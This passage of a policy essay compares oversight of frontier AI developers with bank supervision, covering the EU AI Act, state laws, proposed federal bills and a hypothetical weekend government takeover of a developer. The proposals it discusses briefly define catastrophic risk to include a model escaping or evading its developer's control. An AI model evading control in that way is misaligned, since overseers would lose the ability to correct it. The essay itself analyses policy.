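| US bank supervisors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines, bans and prison |
| EU AI Act | Documents on demand, tests of a model in some cases | Yes | Can restrict or recall a model on the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, though Illinois requires independent audits | Only to follow the company's own safety plan | No | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
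| CAISI | Only by agreement | No | No | Only for lying |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | If conduct is unfair or deceptive | If conduct is unfair or deceptive | Through the courts |
| Export controls | Export records only | As a condition of a licence | Foreign access only | Fines and prison |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce those rules only from 2 August 2026. Under article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it test the model if this information isn't enough, or to investigate a *systemic risk*, roughly a danger big enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint outside experts for this and ask for access to the model, including source code.

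Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one, refuses access or supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which is less than the $2 billion that a developer might save by hiding a problem that would delay a release.

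None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices, as the European Central Bank can with a bank. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. One of its recitals, which explain the law and help courts interpret it, excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer in San Francisco could obey a recall in Europe and keep using the model in the United States.

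### Three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including false statements about these risks. The internal-use summaries are valuable because most other rules apply only once a model is released, but developers write the summaries themselves.

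The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach, which lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The case for disclosure is reasonable, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. An attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, as with any other company, but nobody has a routine right to check a developer's logs against its published plan.

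New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The office will have colleagues who know how to examine a firm, but the law relies on disclosure rather than examination. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states compare developers, but only on what the developers chose to include in their reports.

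Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Its law requires independent audits, which California's and New York's don't, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who file reports, and give directors a quarterly summary. Staff can instead use a hotline at the attorney general's office, which matters if their complaint is about the directors.

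These laws may not last. KPMG (2026) notes that some could face a federal challenge under Executive Order 14365, and several proposals in Congress would have replaced them.

### What Washington does by agreement

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American developer now takes part, according to *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (2026), although no statute requires them to.

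A developer that faked its results for CAISI could still face prosecution, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime. But staying silent is usually not a crime unless another law requires disclosure, and no federal law requires developers to tell CAISI about a new model. Bank examiners are in a much better position because banks must answer their questions.

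An executive order in June kept federal reviews voluntary and created a new classified government assessment of models (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). In practice, the reviews have been less voluntary than the order suggests. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a statute, so it has a reason to describe the present system harshly, but news reports support its general account. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal reported that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model, and complained that the request was excessive for the safety problems officials had found. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats approval before release as the administration's existing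 approach.

This is a kind of supervision, since officials look at a model, press for changes and can delay it. But it has no legal standard. A developer can't know in advance what will satisfy the officials and has no decision to appeal. Nor can the public tell whether a delay came from a safety test or a political grudge. The arrangement also works only if the model goes on sale.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since asked frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor could look at internal deployment as well as products. But the company hires the auditor, and no federal statute specifies what the auditor must see or sets consequences for missing the deadline.

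The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can legally compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had asked about safety incidents. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing, which makes it the federal body closest to having an examiner's power over AI developers. But its authority covers only unfair and deceptive business practices. That would easily include a developer misleading customers about its safeguards, but it would be harder to apply to a developer that used a model in secret and never advertised it.

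### Export controls as an emergency brake

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but they can also affect customers at home, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A company that can't check the nationality of everyone who uses a model may have to switch it off for all of them, which is probably what happened here. The government doesn't have to prove to a judge that a model is dangerous before restricting it, and the export control law exempts most decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Serious violations can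 lead to prison.

The June directive gave the government a way to stop a product quickly, which none of its AI agreements provided. But it is poorly suited to oversight. It provides no information about the model, and because it restricts only foreigners, American staff can keep using the model inside the company. An American chief executive who was misusing the model could have continued to do so even after customers lost access.

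### The dispute with the Department of War

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was over how the department could use the company's models, and had little to do with whether they were safe. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but Anthropic refused to give way.

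On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The label threatened both Anthropic's contract with the department and its business with other military contractors.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law while it considered the case.

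A government is entitled to buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but here officials used their power over a developer to try to get safeguards removed, and then tried to punish the company for refusing. Anyone designing an AI overseer has to plan for this kind of behavior from officials as well as executives. The dispute also helps explain why Anthropic, which has asked for regulation for years, wrote a bill that would make it hard for the government to block a model.

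### What the proposals would add

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. They differ mostly in who inspects the developer and what officials must do before they can stop a model.

| | Who looks inside? | Could officials order changes? | How could they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Yes, to meet federal standards | The Commerce Secretary blocks it |
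| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | As a condition of approval | The regulator withholds approval for release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifiers with a federal licence | They set rules for safety plans, and can order specific changes in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary issues an order that takes effect at once |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | They can't set safety standards | The Commerce Department persuades a court |
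| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, with private verifiers later | Yes, to meet federal standards | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
| Treasury-backed self-regulator | A body with industry input | Undecided | Undecided |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Its toughest requirements would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would get "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. Its work would cover internal use as well as products. It would report to the government at least every six months, and officials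 could demand an extra assessment at any time.

On paper, this access is close to a bank examiner's. A developer that refused it could owe $1 million a day. Developers could impose reasonable security rules on the verifier, but the verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on its access.

The bill's powers to order developers to make changes are much weaker. If a verifier finds that too many employees can copy a model's weights, it recommends a fix, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. The verifier then comments on the reply, and the government receives both the reply and the comments. The July text penalises a developer for failing to reply, but not for replying that it disagrees. A bank that replied this way to a supervisor's "matter requiring attention" could expect a lower rating and eventually a formal order.

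The bill's toughest measures are harsher than those in banking law. If a model's development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could restrict it with immediate effect. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it said otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

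A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but until the Secretary made the order final, a court could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. By contrast, a bank that receives a temporary order can go to court within ten days. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding for each renewal.

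The government's position would look a little like FINMA's with Credit Suisse. It would have mild measures and a drastic one, with little in between for a developer that is careless but not about to cause a disaster.

The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official from using any other means to restrict a model on that ground. This would protect companies from some directives like the one in June, but probably not all, since an official could give a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival.

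Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to a press release on Capitol Releases, though he also saw flaws. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates its new regulator, an under secretary with a long list of duties, in one line of the definitions. The July text also has no whistleblower protections and would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. A critic of an earlier draft, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it blocked state laws.

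Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues say it no longer overrides stronger state laws and is the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version.

### SAFE AI and MONITOR

The SAFE AI Act, which three House members released as a discussion draft on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet federal standards. Of the main bills in Congress, it most resembles bank supervision, because the evaluators would work for the body that can act on their findings.

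It would also let CAISI require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. This is a bit like the asset cap on Wells Fargo, except that capability is much harder to measure than a bank's size.

Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that no industry gets to police itself and that AI shouldn't be an exception. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she promises civil penalties and describes the bill as a floor that states can build on. Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican backer, stresses clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but they object that most of it would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Developers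 could train several new models before the evaluators started work, so during that time the government might be able to stop a dangerous model but have no good way of identifying one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from 3 December, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on private verifiers. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and said the law should require them. Like other rules tied to release, the approval requirement would give the government little power over a model that a company does not release.

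### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

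The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it puts the order into effect and leaves the developer to challenge it in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must first persuade a federal judge, and the developer can presumably keep using the model in the meantime. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

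Bullock objected that the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence, so he expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden the three state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards in their place, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

Anthropic's position has some merit. The company had just been through one dispute in which officials seem to have retaliated against it and another in which they shut off its products at short notice, and a judge is the obvious protection against both. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. But a court that starts from nothing is poorly suited to emergencies. ARI's 72-hour order would be a better compromise, because officials could act at once but would have to justify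 the order within days. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

In November, Amodei asked for more than the draft had offered. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the wait would apply to internal use, enforcing it would require someone who can see when that use began.

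### Government examiners or private verifiers?

Supporters of private verifiers say that the government can't simply hire people to run the right tests, because those tests don't exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article that supports licensing private verifiers, argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Private organisations might develop better methods faster, and several could try different approaches.

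The premise is right. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depend on methods that don't exist yet. But this doesn't mean the verifiers should be private. A private firm can't sell a reliable test if nobody has one, and without a clear standard, a verifier can more easily be lenient without anyone noticing. The argument best supports letting private researchers develop tests while public officials decide whether the results are good enough.

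The more practical argument for using licensed firms is that they can offer salaries a government department can't, and skilled people are scarce. One objection is that a developer under the FRONTIER Act would choose its own verifier. The bill tries to limit the damage with conflict-of-interest rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

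ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for verifiers today. A dedicated team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer's practices, while others tested its models. Private verifiers would be used only where officials certified that there were enough good ones. Eventually each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. The government would always do some examinations itself so that it could judge the quality of the private ones.

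This order seems best because a government that has never examined a developer would struggle to judge a private verifier's report. But it depends on Congress paying for the staff, and ARI admits that the government probably couldn't examine everything on its own as the number of developers and models grew.

### A self-regulator for AI

Complaints about the administration's improvised interventions led to the Treasury-backed plan for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms. According to Claims Journal, AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help set the standards, and the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Hassabis's similar plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for staff and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised it.

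David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, was already unhappy with the existing reviews. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model in July, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval. A self-regulator is meant to address that complaint by making reviews faster and more predictable.

The comparison with FINRA omits the source of FINRA's power. By law, most firms that sell securities to the public must join it. Members must hand over records and answer its questions, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. The AI plan didn't settle what the body would assess, how it would raise money or how the SEC would handle developers whose shares don't trade publicly. Unless membership were compulsory, a developer could leave as soon as it disliked one of the body's requests.

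In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use its strongest power, expelling a brokerage firm, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a public body must oversee a private regulator. An AI self-regulator would likely need the same kind of oversight to stop a model, and the public agency would need enough expertise to check its work.

### The misuse that the definitions leave out

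Most of these proposals are about accidents, weapons and models that escape control. Under the July FRONTIER text, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that evades control, helps with a weapon, or attacks or steals without meaningful human oversight.

The Commerce Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order if a chief executive used a model to spy on a politician, because nobody would die, the model would be following instructions under the executive's close supervision, and the damage to democracy wouldn't be a loss of property. The verifier might never see the relevant logs, because its right of access covers what is reasonably necessary to assess catastrophic risks, and the company could argue that the executive's political projects are unrelated to those risks.

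ARI's blueprint includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address, with large influence operations as the main example. That might cover an executive who tried to swing an election, but probably not one who quietly collected material on a single opponent. Section 481 of the banking code avoids this problem by letting examiners look into all the affairs of the bank. For an AI overseer to catch misuse by the people in charge, the law would have to define the examiner's access as broadly, or add abuse of a model by insiders to the list of things the examiner looks for.

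## Could a government take over an AI developer the way it takes over a failing bank?

The main bills before Congress would all leave a developer's executives in charge of its models. An order to stop using a model won't achieve much if the person who receives it is the one misusing the model. Under banking law, authorities can replace managers who can't or won't obey. In *resolution*, a special legal process, an authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential services running.

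### How the law takes over a bank

The law provides for both a receiver, who winds up or sells a bank, and a *conservator*, who runs it to preserve it. Section 1821 of *Title 12—Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code lists thirteen grounds for appointing either one. Most concern the bank's finances, such as owing more than it owns or being unlikely to meet withdrawals. But an authority can also take over a solvent bank that wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order, conceals its records or refuses to let an examiner inspect them.

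Concealment and refusal to admit examiners would probably be the most useful grounds for taking over an AI developer. An overseer that suspects a chief executive of misusing a model may never be able to prove it from outside, but it can easily prove that the company turned its examiners away.

The takeover of a national bank starts when the OCC appoints the FDIC as receiver. A state supervisor usually closes a state bank and offers the FDIC that role. The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver of any insured bank if that would reduce the cost to the deposit insurance fund. In most federal cases the bank has 30 days to ask a court to remove the FDIC, but the takeover goes ahead in the meantime.

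Once appointed, the FDIC acquires all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers "by operation of law", so nobody has to hand them over. It can dismiss the chief executive, run the branches and transfer loans without asking the borrowers. Most landlords and suppliers can't end their contracts with the bank without the FDIC's consent for 45 days after it becomes conservator, or 90 days after it becomes receiver.

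If the FDIC has no buyer ready, it can set up a *bridge bank*, a temporary bank that takes over the deposits and whatever loans the FDIC chooses. The FDIC appoints the five to ten directors, and the usual capital rules don't apply. A bridge bank can last two years, or five with extensions, but the FDIC tries to sell it much sooner. Creditors can't claim more than they would have received if the FDIC had liquidated the failed bank. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

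Courts can hear a challenge to the appointment and disputes over who is owed what, but section 1821(j) otherwise forbids them to "restrain or affect" the FDIC's use of its powers.

Another provision sets a deadline for supervisors to act. A bank is *critically undercapitalised* when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less. Its supervisor then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, unless it and the FDIC agree that something else would work better. Congress added this rule in 1991, after supervisors had let insolvent savings associations stay open and lose more money.

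An AI overseer couldn't copy the 2% test because it has no comparable measure of danger. But it could be required to act, or explain publicly why it hadn't, if a developer missed a deadline for opening its records, such as fourteen days after a court upheld an examiner's demand.

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government take over large, failing financial companies that aren't banks, such as the investment firm Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in 2008 made the financial crisis much worse. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC normally must each recommend a takeover by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president. If the company objects, a federal judge has 24 hours to rule on whether the Secretary's main findings were arbitrary. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the takeover goes ahead. No administration has used Title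 II, and an AI developer wouldn't qualify because it isn't a financial company.

### The closing of Silicon Valley Bank

By the close of business on Thursday 9 March 2023, the run on Silicon Valley Bank had left it with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). Regulators had tried to help the bank move collateral, but it couldn't make its payments through the Federal Reserve. That evening and the next morning, the bank warned that it expected larger withdrawals on Friday, according to Federal Reserve testimony (2023).

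California's commissioner, Clothilde Hewlett, closed the bank with a two-page order in which she found it insolvent and took possession of its property and business. She also wrote that it had been in sound financial condition before Thursday, which is hard to reconcile with the losses on its bonds.

According to GAO's *2023 Failed Banks* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, Hewlett's department closed the bank at 11:15 on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC moved the insured deposits into a new bank it had just created, and promised that uninsured depositors would get part of their money as early as Monday. Nearly all the deposits were uninsured, so most of the money was frozen. Some companies sold their claims that day for 90 cents on the dollar to pay their staff.

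The FDIC began inviting bids for the bank at 8:15 on Saturday evening, while its staff and the Fed's were preparing the case for protecting every depositor. The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs the insurance fund least, and an exception needs much the same approvals as using Title II.

On Sunday at 10:30 a.m., Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in a CBS interview that the government wasn't considering bailing out the bank's owners. The Fed's board approved the exception at a meeting that began at 1:30 p.m., and the FDIC's board followed soon after five. Yellen gave final approval at 5:56, nineteen minutes before the public heard. The bids received that afternoon covered only the insured deposits, so the FDIC had to restart the sale. It moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, which opened on Monday. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business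 two weeks later.

The takeover worked, in that customers could reach their money after one weekend, but officials changed their plan halfway through. A *living will*, the bank's plan for its own resolution, was supposed to make their job easier. The FDIC had suspended these plans in 2018 and resumed them for the largest banks in 2021. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first in December 2022, and FDIC staff were still reviewing it when the bank failed. They told GAO that it wasn't thorough. For example, it didn't list possible buyers or explain how the bank would communicate in a crisis. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, wasn't due to file a plan until June.

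The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2025) examines how well the agency had prepared for such failures. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024) reports that the inspector general found the FDIC lacked some of the staff and technology it needed and hadn't coordinated its divisions well enough. The FDIC had these problems even though it had resolved more than 500 banks in the previous fifteen years. An AI overseer would be attempting its first takeover, probably with a much smaller staff.

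### Temporary control that has lasted 18 years

The FDIC passed Silicon Valley Bank to a new owner within weeks, but a conservator can stay much longer. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against default. In September 2008, when both faced enormous losses, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), became their conservator. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the arrangement a "time out", but both companies were still in conservatorship in late 2026.

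The Treasury put about $191 billion into the two companies. In 2012 it and the FHFA agreed that the companies would hand over nearly all their future profits, and by 2019 the Treasury had received about $301 billion. Shareholders argued that the agreement violated a conservator's duty to preserve a company. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. The law on Fannie and Freddie lets the FHFA act in its own interests and, by extension, the public's, even where that isn't best for the companies. It also restricts courts in almost the same words as section 1821(j). A jury later awarded some shareholders $612 million for breach of contract, a small fraction of what they had lost.

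The Court also held in *Collins* that the president could dismiss the FHFA's director at will. President Biden replaced the director that same day, so control of two of the world's largest financial companies now changes with the presidency. In June 2026 President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, to serve as acting director of national intelligence as well. Analysts expected this to delay the companies' return to private control (Martinez 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). Trump said a share offering was still under consideration (Wolak 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*), but the effort to privatize the companies had collapsed by November (Pascus 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*).

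The government can also decide who works at Fannie Mae. National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026) describes dismissals in August, some of which an official attributed to AI's growing capability.

Nobody seems to have planned for the conservatorship to last this long. The law set no deadline, the companies became profitable, and each administration could put off a difficult decision. A government that controlled a leading AI developer would have even stronger reasons to delay.

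### Why not use bankruptcy?

The FDIC has a special process for failing banks, which can't use the ordinary bankruptcy courts, but there is no such process for an AI developer that runs out of money. Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general opposed a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Under the deal, the service would keep running and the buyer would get user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

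Character.AI's bankruptcy protected children's data and kept the service online, so bankruptcy can serve the public interest. But finding a buyer took almost two months, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had new managers within minutes. Character.AI also isn't a frontier developer. Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology in 2024, so the company had lost some of what made it valuable long before the auction.

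A more basic limitation is that bankruptcy deals with debt. The company or its unpaid creditors start the case, and a dangerous model doesn't give a government grounds to start one. A profitable developer whose chief executive was spying on politicians would never come before a bankruptcy court. Even if it did, its managers would normally stay in charge while they reorganised it.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal by the think tank New Consensus for handling failed banks and AI companies, describes how a trustee in a large AI bankruptcy might repay creditors by selling the model weights to a foreign rival for far less than they cost to develop, or by shutting down a service that hospitals depend on. The danger from foreign buyers is real, but the proposal somewhat overstates it, since the US government can already block many foreign purchases on security grounds.

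The court might also struggle to tell what the company owns. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), who are bankruptcy lawyers, explain that a bankrupt company may control its own adaptations of a model but not the underlying system. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that a company's old chat messages and code records can be among its most valuable assets, because other developers want them as training data. An overseer investigating misconduct would want to obtain the same messages as evidence before any sale.

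### A weekend takeover of an AI developer

Suppose Congress had given an AI overseer something like the FDIC's powers. An employee reports that the chief executive is using an unreleased model, outside the normal logs, to collect damaging material on politicians. Examiners ask for the company's records of chip use. The company refuses, loses in court and refuses again. The overseer might then plan to take control of the company over a weekend, as the FDIC usually does with failing banks.

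| When | What the overseer does | Does banking have a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5:00 p.m. | Declares the trigger, with a judge's approval | Yes, though a bank usually goes to court afterwards |
| Friday, 5:01 p.m. | Cuts off the executives and replaces the passwords and encryption keys that protect the weights | Partly. A receiver takes over accounts and buildings. |
| Friday night | Stops AI agents that may be following the executives' instructions | No |
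| Friday night onwards | Looks for copies of the weights | No |
| Saturday | Persuades essential staff to stay | Yes, but bank staff are easier to replace |
| Saturday | Tells cloud companies that their contracts continue | Yes |
| Sunday | Decides which models customers can keep using | Partly. A bridge bank can leave bad loans behind. |
| Monday | Reopens the company under temporary managers | Yes |
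| Within 90 days | Returns or sells the company, and deletes any copies the government made | Only for the sale |

The first few minutes of a takeover would matter most, because someone at the company could quickly copy or delete the model. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, and deleting it could be faster. The overseer would therefore need to know in advance who holds the passwords and keys, and to change all of those passwords and keys before anyone at the company heard about the takeover.

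A government takeover might come too late to stop someone from copying the model's weights. The FDIC can try to recover money that a banker sent abroad before a takeover, but an AI overseer might never learn that the chief executive had copied the weights beforehand. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen copy, so the overseer could make it less useful by asking cloud companies to watch for large, unexplained jobs. That wouldn't help if a foreign government supplied the chips.

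The staff could defeat the takeover by leaving. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft before he was reinstated. The FDIC offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. An AI overseer could offer much more, but a competitor could outbid it, and nobody can force researchers to work. The overseer's best chance of keeping them is probably to explain quickly what the executives had done and to retain the existing technical managers it could trust.

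Cloud companies would have less reason to leave if somebody paid them. A developer that spends $30 billion a year on compute needs about $82 million a day, or $7.4 billion over 90 days. The FDIC can draw on a fund that banks pay into. New Consensus proposes a similar fund for AI, paid for partly by a tax on advanced chips and large training runs. Without one, the overseer would have to rely on the company's own revenue, which might fall as soon as customers heard about the takeover.

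Customers could probably keep using the older models. The overseer could leave those running and lock away any unreleased model, much as a bridge bank leaves bad loans with the receiver. This gets harder if the company's engineers depend on the unreleased model to keep everything else working.

If the government sold the company, a competitor might well buy it. New Consensus makes the same complaint about banking, where JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, bought most of First Republic in 2023. The overseer could instead replace the guilty executives and return the company to its shareholders. Either way, the problem of copies would come up again, because the new managers would have to take the government's word that it hadn't kept the weights.

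A living will would make a weekend takeover more realistic. In it, each developer could list every authorised copy of its weights, the people who can unlock those copies, the staff it can't operate without, and the contracts that a supplier could cancel after a change of control. New Consensus would also require developers to deposit their code with a third party. The overseer should rehearse the plan with the developer's staff, because Silicon Valley Bank's example shows that a plan is of little use if nobody has checked it. The list would need protecting, so examiners might do best to read it on site.

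### Has anyone proposed this?

Very little has been published on how to resolve a failing AI developer. New Consensus has the one detailed proposal, though it mainly addresses a financial crash after an AI bubble. Under the proposal, a council of officials would designate AI companies whose failure would disrupt hospitals, banks or the government. If one of them was failing or likely to fail, a new agency called FDIC-Tech would become its conservator, remove its managers and keep its services running. The agency could forbid the company from deleting its weights, even if a contract required it to. The company would then permanently become a public institution.

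These powers would be useful in the weekend takeover, especially the ban on deletion. But they apply only once a company is insolvent, so FDIC-Tech couldn't use them against a rich company that was misusing its models. The proposal would also give academic and non-profit researchers access to the failed company's weights under safety rules. That would increase the number of people who might leak them.

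Other proposals stop short of a takeover. ARI's proposed emergency order, for example, would leave the company's managers in place. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, as a sign of contingency planning. The article predicts that Washington will take control in stages, through reporting rules, defence contracts and conditions on training, and will consider a formal takeover only after those measures fail or a crisis begins.

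### Seizure without a statute, and compensation

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) would be an obstacle for a president who tried to take over an AI developer without waiting for Congress. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised this, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful.

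The same reasoning would probably apply to AI. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953. New Consensus would use the surviving part of the Act to "allocate" a failing company's compute and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech, which seems very different from directing who gets scarce materials first. Some narrow seizure laws remain, including one from 1948 for companies that refuse certain military orders. A president might try to stretch that law to cover a developer that wouldn't supply the armed forces.

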